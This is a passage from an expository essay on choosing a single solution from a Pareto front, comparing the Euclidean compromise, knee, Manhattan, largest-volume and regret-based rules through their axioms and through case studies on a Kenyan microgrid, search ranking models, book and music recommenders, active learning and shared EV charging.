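There are five axioms, some of them similar to Nash's. The rule must choose a Pareto-optimal point and treat symmetric sets symmetrically. Adding a constant to an objective must shift the chosen point by the same constant in that objective. Removing options that were not chosen must leave the choice unchanged, as long as the utopia point stays the same. The projection axiom lets the decision maker ignore an objective if all Pareto-optimal points have the same value on it.

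The sixth axiom, scaling, is specific to the Euclidean rule. On the straight front y = 1 − x, symmetry gives (0.5, 0.5). If we double all values of x, the front runs from (0, 1) to (2, 0), and Nash's scale invariance would move the choice to (1, 0.5). The scaling axiom instead requires the ratio of the first loss to the second to halve, which gives (0.4, 0.8). Doubling the numbers counts as doubling the harm, so the rule accepts a loss of only 20% of the range of x, against 80% of the range of y.

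The proof resembles Nash's. A circle around the utopia point touches the front at the Euclidean compromise, and the common tangent bounds a triangle of outcomes that contains the original set. This triangle is a stretched version of a symmetric one, so symmetry and the scaling axiom determine its solution. By independence, the original set has the same solution. On the example front, the tangent meets the axes at x = 0.83 and y = 0.71. The scaling axiom requires losses in the ratio 0.71 to 0.83, which is the ratio of 0.348 to 0.410.

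Normalising first breaks the scaling axiom. After normalisation, doubling x has no effect, so the choice in the original units becomes (1, 0.5), and independence also requires the nadir point to stay the same. The theorem therefore supports the Euclidean rule when the losses already share a meaningful unit, such as costs in euros, but not the usual practice of normalising price and speed and then measuring distance. Voorneveld, van den Nouweland and McLean (2011) examine this question further in *Axiomatizations of the Euclidean compromise solution*.

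Voorneveld and van den Nouweland also describe a duality between the two fields. In bargaining theory, one starts from a bad disagreement point and works up, while in compromise theory one starts from the utopia point and works down to the closest feasible outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses both points. They credit a 1999 working paper by Conley, McLean and Wilkie with an interesting discussion of this duality, but they find several imprecisions in its treatment of multi-objective optimisation. That paper also contains a more complicated axiom related to the scaling axiom.

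The tangents in the two proofs give the weights each rule implicitly places on the objectives. At the volume point, these are inversely proportional to the gains (weights of 0.464 and 0.536 on the example front). At the Euclidean compromise, they are proportional to the losses (weights of 0.459 and 0.541).

### A decision maker with unknown weights

Another argument for knees does not involve bargaining. Suppose one person will use the solution and wants to minimise wx + (1 − w)y, but nobody knows w. Branke and colleagues made this assumption when they proposed expected marginal utility. If the front has a sharp corner at (0.1, 0.1), that corner is the best choice for every w between 0.1 and 0.9, so an analyst can recommend it without knowing w.

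On a smooth front, each interior point is best for at most one weight, so this argument does not apply, but a different one does. If w has an average of one half, as it does when all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the expected weighted loss of a solution is (x + y)/2. The solution with the smallest Manhattan distance therefore has the smallest expected loss.

A cautious analyst might reasonably minimise the largest regret instead of the expected value. Regret is how much higher a person's weighted loss is than under the best choice for that person's w. The largest regret always occurs at w = 1 or w = 0, where it equals x or y, so minimising it selects the equal-loss point. The table gives both criteria for the example front, with w equally likely to take any value.

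| Choice | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Knee | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| Largest volume | 0.153 | 0.423 |
| Euclidean compromise | 0.154 | 0.410 |
| Equal loss | 0.157 | 0.382 |

The knee has the lowest average regret, but only by 0.007 or less, and it has the highest maximum regret. Not knowing the linear weights is therefore a weak reason to choose the knee on a gently curved front.

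The argument also assumes linearity, so an increase in a loss from 0.1 to 0.2 is as bad as one from 0.8 to 0.9. A car buyer may hardly notice a drop from 232 to 221 km/h but strongly object to one from 142 to 131. We can represent such a buyer by replacing x and y with v(x) and v(y), where v measures the dissatisfaction from a loss. If w again averages one half, the best choice minimises v(x) + v(y), and different functions v lead to different rules.

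| Dissatisfaction v from a loss l | Resulting rule | Increase from 0.1 to 0.2 | Increase from 0.8 to 0.9 | Increase from 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | Manhattan | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| l² | Euclidean | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| −ln(1 − l) | Largest volume | 0.12 | 0.69 | Unlimited |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The logarithm turns the product of the gains into a sum, and its penalty grows without bound as an objective approaches its nadir value. The Euclidean rule barely penalizes the first small loss, because the slope of l² is zero at l = 0.

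Someone who knows nothing about the weights can still defend any of the three rules, depending on how they think dissatisfaction grows with loss. This is often easier to judge than the weights because it concerns one objective at a time. Most drivers can say whether a drop from 142 to 131 km/h would bother them more than a drop from 232 to 221.

### The objection that objectives are not bargainers

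Objectives such as speed and price have no rights, so a buyer who chooses a slow car is not being unfair to speed. Braun, who takes most of the axioms from welfare economics, warns that "objectives are not humans" and that each axiom needs a new justification.

Equity is the clearest example. Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving a fixed amount from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, provided the poorer person does not overtake the richer one. Braun shows that such transfers leave a sum of losses unchanged, while the product favours them if all objectives have the same nadir value. Fairness justifies the principle for people, but the only justification for objectives is that large losses hurt more than proportionally, as in the last two rows of the table above. This may be true of speed but not of cost, since losing 1,000 euros may matter about as much to a large company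 whether it has already spent one million or two.

Nash's utilities also differ from engineering measurements, such as a speed in km/h, because they come from a person's choices between gambles and so already reflect how that person values successive gains. Nash's axioms therefore do not guarantee the same choice after a nonlinear change of measure, such as reporting a standard deviation instead of a variance.

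The bargaining interpretation is literal when the objectives belong to different people. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, consider problems such as planning drone routes, where a regulator wants safety and an operator wants low costs. Each party has several objectives of its own. They score a set of solutions separately for each party and combine the scores with a Nash product, which balances the interests of the parties rather than the individual objectives. They object that a simple average can improve even when one party becomes much worse off, which is a strong objection here because a real party bears the loss.

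In *Reason-Based Choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2009) also defend the bargaining model for a single person. They model a person with two conflicting criteria as two inner "selves" who bargain, to explain two patterns from experiments. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose the option now in the middle. In the attraction effect, adding an option that only one existing option dominates makes people more likely to choose that existing option.

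Their solution scores each option on each criterion by the number of options it beats, and selects the option whose lower score is highest. With only the Beetle and the BMW, each wins on one criterion and loses on the other, so they tie. Adding the Ferrari puts the BMW in the middle of both rankings, so it wins with a lower score of 1 against 0 for the others. Adding the Lincoln instead also makes the BMW win by 1 to 0, because the BMW beats the Lincoln on both criteria and the Beetle beats it only on price.

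The model shows that bargaining can describe how people resolve conflicts between criteria, but it gives weaker support for using a bargaining rule to advise them. De Clippel and Eliaz present the two effects as violations of rational choice, and a buyer undecided between the Beetle and the BMW learns nothing new about either car when the Lincoln becomes an option.

### A default or a short list

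The best reply to these objections is that a company may have to deploy one model when nobody can state weights. It then needs a default, and a balanced solution is usually safer than one at an end of the front. Chiu and colleagues point out that stating numerical preferences can be a heavy burden, especially with many objectives.

An analyst who uses the Manhattan rule as a default can make its assumptions explicit by reporting the range of exchange rates for which its choice is correct. For example, the BMW is the best of the four cars for any buyer who values an extra km/h at between 522 and 2,273 euros. Most buyers can tell whether they fall in this range, even if they could not have named a figure themselves. On a smooth front, where each point is correct for only one exchange rate, the analyst can report the rate at the chosen point and ask whether the decision maker's own rate is higher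 or lower.

The alternative is to show the decision maker a few solutions. Boehmer and Wittmann (2026), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, compare three ways to choose a short list of a given length, all based on Manhattan distance:

- Uniformity makes the smallest distance between any two listed solutions as large as possible.
- Coverage makes the largest distance from an unlisted solution to its nearest listed one as small as possible.
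- Directed coverage, their own proposal, works like coverage but counts only the objectives on which the unlisted solution is better.

If only two of the Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari can be listed, uniformity selects the Beetle and the Ferrari because they are farthest apart. Coverage ranks this pair and the Beetle with the BMW equally, since the worst distance is 0.71 in both cases. Directed coverage selects the Beetle and the BMW, because a buyer who wanted the Ferrari loses only 0.20 of the speed range by taking the BMW, whereas a buyer who wanted the BMW loses at least 0.52 if the list omits it.

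Boehmer and Wittmann also test the three measures against axioms. Monotonicity requires that improving a listed solution never removes it from the list, and only directed coverage satisfies it. Uniformity and coverage can drop an improved solution because the improvement moves it closer to the others. Split-proofness requires that a solution not gain extra places when two almost identical versions replace it, and only uniformity satisfies it. Neither axiom settles the choice of measure, which Boehmer and Wittmann argue depends on whether the decision maker wants variety, a faithful summary of the front or high-quality solutions.

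For a short list of one, coverage and directed coverage both select the equal-loss point on a continuous front with two normalised losses, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. For directed coverage, this is because the unlisted solutions that improve most on the listed point (x, y) are the two ends of the front, which improve on it by x and y respectively. The best single choice therefore minimises the larger of x and y. Each further place on the list leaves more of the decision to the person.

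Computing the best list is also harder than choosing a single point. Boehmer and Wittmann prove that finding the best list under uniformity or coverage is NP-hard with three objectives, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Efficient algorithms exist for two objectives.

In experiments that de Clippel and Eliaz describe, people were evenly split between two options until a third was added, after which most favoured one of the original two. Adding the Ferrari to a list of the Beetle and the BMW may therefore lead more people to buy the BMW, even if nobody buys the Ferrari. Asking buyers what they would pay for an extra km/h before showing them any cars could reduce this effect.

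## What happens on real fronts

*Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* applies the knee rule and the Euclidean compromise to the same two fronts. On one front, electricity costs 0.401 US dollars per kilowatt-hour with the knee solution and 0.217 with the Euclidean compromise.

### A power system for a community in Kenya

The study designs a power system for Timbila, a rural community with no grid connection. Each design combines solar modules, wind turbines, a battery and a backup diesel generator. An hourly simulation of one year gives five losses: the cost per kilowatt-hour, the emissions, the share of demand left unserved, the share of generated energy dumped, and the share of energy from diesel. A search produced a front of 200 designs with a 16-kilowatt generator.

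This generator can cover the highest demand alone, so every design serves the full demand and the study drops demand served as an objective. It rescales each of the other four objectives by its range on the front. The knee is the design farthest below the hyperplane (a plane generalized to more than three dimensions) through the ends of the front.

| Design | Cost (USD/kWh) | Emissions (kg a year) | Energy dumped | Renewable share |
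|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0.186 | 1,375 | 10.1% | 98.2% |
| Lowest emissions | 0.271 | 0 | 39.1% | 100% |
| Least energy dumped | 0.392 | 27,073 | 0.0% | 53.4% |
| Knee | 0.401 | 16,602 | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| Euclidean compromise | 0.217 | 2,508 | 6.6% | 96.5% |

The knee is better than the compromise only on dumped energy. It dumps almost nothing because it has about half as many solar modules (144 against 278), and the diesel generator makes up much of the difference. At Timbila's use of about 74,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the knee would cost the community about 13,600 dollars a year more and emit 14 tonnes more. The extra cost is roughly 2.50 dollars for each kilowatt-hour no longer dumped, over ten times the price of a kilowatt-hour from the compromise. Dumping surplus solar energy does little harm, and the compromise's price already includes the panels that produced it. The study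 notes that a designer who does not value dump reduction highly would not choose the knee.

The ends of the front explain why the rule went so far. Emissions and the diesel share are almost the same objective, because the generator is the only source of both, and one design is best on both. The four objectives therefore have only three different ends, too few to fix a hyperplane. Merging the two objectives leaves an ordinary plane through the three ends. With cost in dollars per kilowatt-hour and dumped energy as a fraction, the quantity

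emissions − 107,000 × cost + 36,100 × dumped energy

is about −14,900 at all three ends, and it falls with distance below the plane. It is −18,300 at the compromise and −26,300 at the knee, the lowest value among the designs that the study lists. The weight on cost is negative, so a price rise of one cent per kilowatt-hour improves the score as much as cutting emissions by 1,070 kilograms a year. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp met the same failure in their heating and ventilation problem. Here the cheapest design causes it, with only 5% of the highest emissions and about a quarter of the most dumped energy.

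The Manhattan rule does not have this problem. When the losses are normalised by the ranges of the listed designs, the four losses sum to about 2.2 for the knee and 0.5 for the compromise. The cheapest design has the smallest sum, 0.35. The study did not apply the volume rule, but the cheapest design also has the largest volume of those listed, 0.68 against 0.60 for the compromise. The knee has zero volume because its cost is the highest on the list. Some of the 200 designs could score better than any of those listed.

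With a 7-kilowatt generator, unserved demand varies between designs. The study computed a second front for this case with four objectives: cost, emissions, unserved demand and dumped energy.

| Design | Cost (USD/kWh) | Emissions (kg a year) | Demand unserved | Energy dumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 0.231 | 3,983 | 0.69% | 2.5% |
| Euclidean compromise | 0.177 | 3,185 | 0.54% | 6.6% |

The knee is again better than the compromise only on dumped energy, but here it costs 31% more rather than 85% more. Emissions and unserved demand rise together on this front, so they act as one objective. The plane through the ends of the front again puts a negative weight on cost.

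### How the microgrid study judged its designs

In the microgrid study, a design is better if it stays cheap, clean and reliable when the weather and demand change. The study simulated 500 artificial years by reshuffling the days of 2018 within each month, varying each year's total sun and wind, and adding noise to the demand. The knee from the 16-kilowatt front had the highest cost and emissions of the six designs compared in detail, and its cost lay between 0.350 and 0.438 dollars in 90% of the years. The six did not include the Euclidean compromise.

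The simulated years also changed the ranking of other designs, and here the choice of objectives mattered at least as much as the choice of formula. The study's main design, which minimises an equally weighted sum of the five objectives, costs 0.184 dollars. TOPSIS ranked it 87th out of 201 when applied to average cost, cost in the worst 5% of years, average emissions and the chance of unserved demand. The top-ranked design has a 31% larger solar array. It costs 2% more on average but 10% less in the worst years, and it cuts average emissions by 84%.

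The search had limits that could affect the result of any rule. Minimising the equally weighted sum directly gave a better score on that sum than any of the 200 designs on the front, so the computed front has gaps. The search also capped the battery at 400 kilowatt-hours. The knee and 78 other designs have batteries of that size, and a higher cap could have moved the ends of the front.

Equal weights can also hide a serious failure. When the search could choose the generator's size as well, the equally weighted sum led to a design with no generator. That design left 11% of demand unserved, because losing a tenth of the demand adds only 0.02 to the sum. The study then set explicit limits on unserved demand. Serving all demand costs $0.183 per kilowatt-hour, allowing 1% to go unserved costs $0.163, and allowing 5% costs $0.146. A community can choose among these options without understanding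 the weights.

### Ranking models for a search engine

Paparella and colleagues compared selection rules on fronts of trained models. For search, they tested five neural networks and 11 models built with LambdaMART, a method that ranks documents by combining many decision trees, on 6,306 queries from MSN30K, a public dataset for learning to rank. The two objectives were the time needed to score one document and accuracy, measured by nDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that is highest when the most relevant documents come first.

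The objectives, accuracy loss (1 − nDCG) and time, were not normalised. The loss is about 0.48 and the times are at most 0.000015 seconds, so the squared time adds almost nothing to the distance. The Euclidean rule therefore chose the most accurate LambdaMART model, with 878 trees. Its nDCG is given as 0.5228 in the results table and 0.5225 in the text, but the table lists 0.5225 for a model with 500 trees. The volume rule chose a model with an nDCG of 0.5179 that is about eight times faster.

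The volume rule favoured fast models because its reference point was an nDCG of 0.5 and a time of 20 microseconds. From the fastest to the slowest model in the table below, the gain in time over that point falls from 18.2 to 5.0 microseconds, while the gain in nDCG rises only from 0.0179 to 0.0228. Moving the reference nDCG from 0.5 to 0.505 would change the choice to the model with 300 trees and 64 leaves per tree.

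The table normalises the four published models between their own best and worst values and applies all three rules.

| Trees, leaves per tree | nDCG | Microseconds per document | Manhattan distance | Euclidean distance | Box volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 32 | 0.5179 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 300, 64 | 0.5212 | 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 500, 64 | 0.5225 | 9.2 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
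| 878, 64 | 0.5228 | 15.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

All three rules now select the model with 300 trees and 64 leaves, which neither the volume rule nor the Euclidean rule selected on the raw values. The Manhattan margin is small, at 0.599 against 0.620, and rounding nDCG to four decimals could reverse it. The margins for the other two rules are large enough that rounding would not reverse them.

The result may not hold for the whole front, because the published table contains only models that at least one rule chose. Paparella and colleagues describe the model with 32 leaves as an inner point of the front, so the front must also contain faster, less accurate models. If one of them had an nDCG of 0.505 and took 0.5 microseconds, the ranges of nDCG and time would both grow, and all three rules would select the model with 32 leaves, which the volume rule chose on the raw values.

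Paparella and colleagues also added energy per document as a third objective. The published models all use about 60 watts, so energy is almost proportional to time and the third objective counts speed twice. On the raw values, the volume and Euclidean rules selected the same solutions as they did with two objectives.

The results for the neural networks were similar. The Euclidean rule selected a network with an nDCG of 0.5185, and the volume rule selected one with 0.5144 that is about three times faster. Paparella and colleagues consider the more accurate choices better because they gain considerable accuracy for a small loss of speed. That judgement depends on how much speed is worth, and a company that pays for the servers might disagree.

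### Recommending books and music

Paparella and colleagues trained one recommendation model with 48 values of a single setting, λ, which controls how strongly training discourages large weights. They used book data from Goodreads and music data from Amazon. One objective is recall, the share of a user's later choices that the model had recommended. The other is the share of recommendations that come from the long tail of unpopular items, which benefits authors and musicians with small audiences when it is high.

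They normalised the objectives this time, but measured the volume from a reference point of zero recall and zero long-tail share. Neither can fall below zero, but the worst values on the fronts are well above it. Judging by the published scores, recall on the Amazon front ranges only from about 6.2% to 9.6%, so measuring from zero makes differences in recall count for less. The table includes the largest-volume choice recomputed with the worst values on the front as the reference point, for the published settings only.

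| Rule | Goodreads: λ | Recall | Long tail | Amazon: λ | Recall | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted mean (smallest Manhattan distance) | 0.3 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 10 | 8.5% | 13.1% |
| Largest volume, from zero | 0.5 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 1 | 6.8% | 19.0% |
| Largest volume, from the nadir (recomputed) | 1 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 10 | 8.5% | 13.1% |
| Euclidean compromise | 1 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 10 | 8.5% | 13.1% |

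The volume rule agrees with the Euclidean rule on both datasets when the volume is measured from the nadir. The disagreement that Paparella and colleagues report between them therefore comes from the choice of reference point.

### A distance for each user

A recall of 5% is an average over thousands of users, and two models with the same average can perform very differently for individual users. Paparella and colleagues therefore propose the Population Distance from Utopia, which sums each user's squared distance from the utopia point and selects the model with the smallest total. In search, queries take the place of users. The published formula takes the logarithm of the total, which does not change the ranking.

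If all users share one utopia point, the total squared distance divided by the number of users equals the squared distance of the average result from the utopia point plus the variance of the results across users. The rule therefore penalises models that give some users much worse results than others. Suppose there is one score, with a best value of 1. One model gives two users 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.2. The second has the higher average, 0.55, but its squared distances add up to 0.65, against 0.50 for the first.

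Paparella and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the distances follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and looking for the model that makes them most likely. Distances are never negative, so they cannot follow that distribution. A normal distribution restricted to positive values would lead to the same rule, so the flaw affects the argument for the rule but not the ranking it produces.

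On Goodreads, the new rule selects λ = 0.5 and the Euclidean rule selects λ = 1, with average distances per user of 1.350 and 1.352. On Amazon Music, the new rule selects λ = 0.3 and the Euclidean rule selects λ = 10, with average distances of 1.236 and 1.279. Paparella and colleagues cite these averages to confirm that the spread of users matters. But the new rule minimises almost the same quantity, so a low average for its own choice is little evidence that users are better off. All four averages are also close to 1.414, the distance for a user who scores zero on both objectives.

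The rule can also use a separate utopia point for each user. Paparella and colleagues set each user's target for the long-tail share from the popularity of the items the user had already chosen. The average target is 0.65 on Goodreads and 0.83 on Amazon Music. On Amazon Music, the choice stays at λ = 0.3. On Goodreads, it moves to λ = 60, which almost doubles recall to 8.2% but cuts the long-tail share from 4.4% to 1.1%.

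They say this model follows users' tastes better because the gap between target and result varies less from user to user (0.036 against 0.039). This is a weak reason, since the average target is 65% and the new choice moves the long-tail share further from it. More plausibly, both settings miss the targets so badly that the difference in recall decides the choice.

### Choosing which simulation to run next

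*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning* compares the knee with the Euclidean compromise on a task that requires hundreds of choices, which is to estimate how likely a structure is to fail using as few simulations as possible. A statistical model predicts the outcomes of a million candidate simulations. The rule then chooses between a candidate close to the predicted boundary between safety and failure and one whose outcome is very uncertain. These two criteria form a front, which the study normalises again at every step.

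In this study, a strategy is better if it needs fewer simulations before the estimated failure probability reaches a set accuracy and stays there for several steps. The study ran 11 strategies from 15 random starts on each of six benchmark problems, then ranked the 165 runs on each problem. The knee had a better average rank than the compromise on all six, although on one the ranks were nearly equal, at 87.8 and 87.9. On a vibration problem with six variables, the knee needed a median of 292 simulations and the compromise needed 378.

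Overall, the knee rule came eighth out of 11 and the compromise rule last. On the hardest oscillator problem, more than half of the runs under each rule failed to reach the target within 500 simulations. In a further test with 40 variables, the compromise came fourth and the knee sixth.

One strategy uses a weighted distance to the utopia point, with all the weight on uncertainty at the start and a shift to the failure boundary over 50 steps. It came second on the six problems, with an average rank of 63 against 95 for the unweighted compromise. In the test with 40 variables it fell to ninth, and a version that adjusts the weights as the estimate settles came first. An analyst who knows that early steps should explore gains more from using that knowledge to set the weights than from switching between the knee and the compromise.

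This evidence comes from long sequences of choices, each of which changes the next front, so it does not show which rule makes the better single choice. The study also did not include the volume rule.

### Two companies sharing chargers

*Collaborative Charging Scheduling via Balanced Bounding Box Methods* (Zhou, Kulcsár and Wu, 2025) applies a product of gains and a distance rule to a conflict between two companies. The companies rent charging stations together for their electric vehicles, and each wants to keep its own costs low. The stations, prices and map come from Gothenburg, Sweden, while the vehicles and their charging needs are simulated. The three main cases have 20, 30 and 40 vehicles.

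The product rule multiplies the companies' savings over what each would pay without cooperation. Its exponents, π and 1 − π, express the companies' bargaining power, and with equal power it is the volume rule. The cost of working alone is a meaningful reference point because no company would accept a schedule that costs more. The distance rule normalises each company's cost between its lowest possible cost and its cost of working alone. Its exponent, α, is the p of the distance formula. Zhou and colleagues also call the closest point a Nash bargaining solution, but that term applies only to the product rule's solution.

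With 40 vehicles, the distance rule with any α of 3 or more selects the same schedule as the product rule with π between 0.40 and 0.48. The plain volume rule uses equal power (π = 0.5), which is just outside this range, so it selects a different schedule. This fits the order derived for convex fronts, where the volume point corresponds to an exponent between 1 and 2.

With 20 vehicles, the same schedule is closest to the utopia point for both α = 1 and α = ∞, so it has the smallest total loss and the smallest worst loss. With two objectives, such a solution is also the closest for every exponent in between and has the largest box, because these rules penalise large losses more than proportionally and every alternative has at least as high a total and worst loss. Comparing the total and the worst loss is therefore a quick way to check whether the rules agree.

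Zhou and colleagues mainly study how to compute the front faster without losing much accuracy. Their methods skip schedules that are close to ones already found. The thinned fronts led to nearly the same final choices as the full ones, especially under the distance rule. This is good evidence that the choices are stable in these cases, but the full fronts had only 9, 8 and 17 schedules, so there were few alternatives to choose from.

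### What people would have chosen

None of these four studies compared a rule's choice with what people would choose from the same front. The residents of Timbila did not choose between power systems, and the two companies in Gothenburg did not negotiate. In the recommendation study, recall reflects what users chose, but nobody asked them how much recall they would give up for less familiar books.

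The robot-gait study by Gupta and colleagues compares two ways of finding knees, not two ways of choosing a solution. On benchmark problems, the methods are judged by whether they find knees whose positions are already known. The knees on the robot's front are not known in advance, so agreement between the angle and utility methods shows that the front bends in those places, but not that a designer would want to choose a solution there.

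The Goodreads front would suit a direct test because the rules chose settings with clearly different results. The company could randomly assign readers to recommendations from λ = 0.3, 0.5, 1 or 60 and compare how many of the recommended books each group finishes. This would measure only how well the settings serve readers. Writers of less popular books have an interest in the long-tail share, and readers' behaviour cannot show how much weight that interest deserves.
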